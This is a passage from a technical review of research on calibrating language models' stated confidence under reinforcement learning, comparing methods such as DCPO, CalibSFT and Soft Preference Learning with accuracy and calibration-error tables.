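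Their remedy, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), separates the two goals by giving solution tokens an advantage based only on correctness and confidence tokens a separate advantage. The target for stated confidence is a weighted average of the rollout's own correctness and its group's accuracy. With equal weights and six of eight rollouts correct, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes group accuracy, which estimates the chance of solving the question, from a rollout's own result, which bears on whether a particular answer is right.

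DCPO penalises the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and a target, so reporting the true probability doesn't always minimise the penalty. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the target is its own correctness, reporting 100% confidence gives an average error of 0.30, while reporting 70% gives 0.42. Using group accuracy as the target should fix this, but in the experiments it gave a higher expected calibration error (ECE) on its own (0.209) than the rollout's own correctness did (0.138). Mixing the two targets gave 0.128.

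Wang, Luo and colleagues tested both methods on the same starting model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows each study's average results on maths when the model also states its confidence.

| Training | Accuracy (%), Ma and colleagues | ECE, Ma and colleagues | Accuracy (%), Wang, Luo and colleagues | ECE, Wang, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 0.435 | 59.3 | 0.344 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 57.4 | 0.372 | 64.2 | 0.315 |
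| Damani and colleagues' reward | 56.5 | 0.139 | 65.3 | 0.145 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 | 64.7 | 0.122 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy by about one point in the first study and raised it by one in the second, so the evidence for an unavoidable trade-off is weak. The largest loss that Ma and colleagues highlight, from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024, is about two of 30 problems. DCPO still has the lower ECE in both studies.

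Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, improved both accuracy and calibration without rewarding calibration. After each attempt, the model predicts whether the attempt succeeded, and a wrong prediction gives that attempt more weight in training. In one version, average accuracy on science questions rose from 63.0% to 65.7%. Late in training, 20.9% of predicted successes were failures, compared with 34.2% for the baseline. Giving extra weight to randomly chosen attempts instead raised accuracy almost as much, to 65.4%, but 33.3% of predicted successes were still failures. The predictions therefore seem to have helped calibration more than accuracy.

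### Direct tests of variety and calibration

Few studies of added variety measure calibration. The results described earlier for DARLING, DQO, DIVER, uniqueness-aware training and differential smoothing cover accuracy and variety, neither of which determines calibration. Two groups did measure it, Slocum and colleagues when testing a reward for unpredictability and Puri and colleagues when testing lists of answers. Both methods vary the final answers, so neither test isolates the effect of reasoning in different ways to the same answer. A direct test would train matched models with and without a reward for using different strategies, then compare how well agreement among their samples predicts correctness.

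*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how preference training exaggerates majorities. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses that were equally likely before training, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β = 0.1 gives that response 99.9999% of the probability. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into a term with weight α that rewards unpredictability and a term with weight β that favours text likely under the reference model. In the same example, the majority's choice still gets 99.9% of the probability at α = 0.2, but at α = 1 it gets 80%, the same as its share of support.

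That is calibration to people's preferences, which would also preserve a popular misconception's share of the answers. To test factual calibration separately, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on preference pairs and tested it on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to each answer letter. Ordinary preference training worsened calibration. Raising α relative to β made calibration better than the starting model's, with about the same accuracy.

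This result fits the case where spreading out the answers corrects overconfidence. It doesn't show that variety in reasoning helps, because each answer was a single letter. Slocum and colleagues also note that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even, can restore lost variety in multiple-choice answers without retraining.

Improving calibration can also reduce variety. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies a different kind of calibration, which compares how unpredictable a model's text is with how unpredictable human text is to the model. All current methods for improving this calibration reduce diversity, though the paper gives theoretical evidence that this reduction is avoidable.

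Puri and colleagues extended Damani's reward to lists of K answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty over the list. In one medical example, the model listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. If only pneumonia is right, the penalties are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.09. They average about 0.25, so the reward is about 0.75.

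The table gives ECE for the first answer in each list, or for the only answer of a single-answer model.

| Task | One answer, correctness only | Three answers, correctness only | One answer, with confidence reward | Three answers, with confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Trivia with missing evidence | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Coding | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

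Without the confidence reward, training a model to give three answers instead of one lowered the error on every task, possibly because listing alternatives makes a model less likely to express certainty about its first answer. With the confidence reward, giving three answers made no real difference on diagnosis, where the Brier score was 0.24 either way. It helped on coding but more than doubled the error on trivia.

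The coding figures need some caution, because the ECE of 0.54 reported for the three-answer model without the confidence reward is slightly higher than it would have been if the model had stated 100% confidence every time. Its first-answer accuracy was 49%, so constant 100% confidence would have given an ECE of 0.51.

Puri and colleagues attribute the trivia result to the model's tendency to give confidences that sum to 1. Each question has one right answer, and only 27% of the lists contained it. A well-calibrated model might report 0.15, 0.07 and 0.05. If the three numbers must sum to 1, at least one has to be 0.33 or higher. In principle, the reward should correct this, but the model rarely produced smaller totals during training.

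Not every list can have summed to 1. The calibration error for whole lists would then have been 0.73, but the reported figure is 0.44. That figure implies an average total of at most 0.71, which is still far too high.

Stated confidence matters more when a system selects answers for variety, because the selection discards information about how often the model gave each answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a model debate a question. The debate starts from a set of answers chosen to be as different as possible, so if the model gave one answer eight times and another twice, each could appear just once. The researchers train the copies to state calibrated confidence and to take one another's confidence into account. Their methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six question-answering tests.

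### Narrow ranges of stated confidence

Training can't easily reward a confidence level the model never states, and the habit of summing to 1 is one case of this wider problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from three models. Most stated confidences were at a few high values, even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5.

The cause resembles the drift towards algebra in the logit calculation. The update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model writes "50%" once in a thousand responses, the update towards that value is at most a thousandth of the difference in reward, no matter how accurate 50% would be.

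Training Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward lowered ECE, but the model became no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its confidence had mostly shifted between a few dominant values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a more complete failure with a similar reward. Over 437 training steps on trivia questions, a 14-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the result doesn't show that the reward usually fails.

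Wang, Luo and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of confidence values before reward training begins. They sample 50 responses per question and set each response's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.7 for a right response and 0.2 for a wrong one. The model then imitates equal numbers of responses at each target level, learning confidence from all of them but reasoning only from the correct ones.

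Starting from CalibSFT lowered the ECE of Damani's method from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general reasoning. Accuracy rose by about two points on each. ECE also fell for the four other methods tested, including DCPO. In these experiments, a wider variety of confidence values improved calibration without any reward for varied solutions.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards variety in a model's confidence scores during reward training. One bonus favours parts of the confidence scale that the model rarely uses, and another favours distinct values, so that the model doesn't give 0.8 or 0.9 to everything. The aim is to rank answers by reliability. Neither bonus depends on whether an answer is right, so each could distort calibration if used alone. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on every kind of question shouldn't spread its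 confidence evenly from 0 to 1.

### Instruction tuning, confidence and wording

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) looked for a link between variety and calibration at an earlier stage of training. It compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests, which gives nine comparisons. Each model chose an answer, stated its confidence and wrote five explanations. The table shows how often each measure rose or fell after instruction tuning.

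| Measure | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 9 | 0 |
| Difference in wording between explanations | 0 | 9 |
| Share of distinct word pairs | 3 | 6 |
| ECE from the probabilities of the answers | 9 | 0 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 3 | 6 |

The explanations became more alike in every comparison, but the calibration of stated confidence improved in six and worsened in three. Calibration improved partly because some base models had been underconfident. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the Llama base model was right 82% of the time but stated an average confidence of 49%. Its tuned version was equally accurate and stated an average confidence of 90%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.33 to 0.085.

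Proskurina and colleagues also examined commonsense questions on which the tuned and untuned versions of a model chose the same answer, and cut the explanations to equal length. The tuned versions' explanations were still more alike than the untuned versions'. A test of varied reasoning should hold the answer fixed, as this one does, but it measures wording rather than strategy. Instruction tuning also changed confidence and wording together, so the study can't show what would happen to calibration if training increased variety alone.
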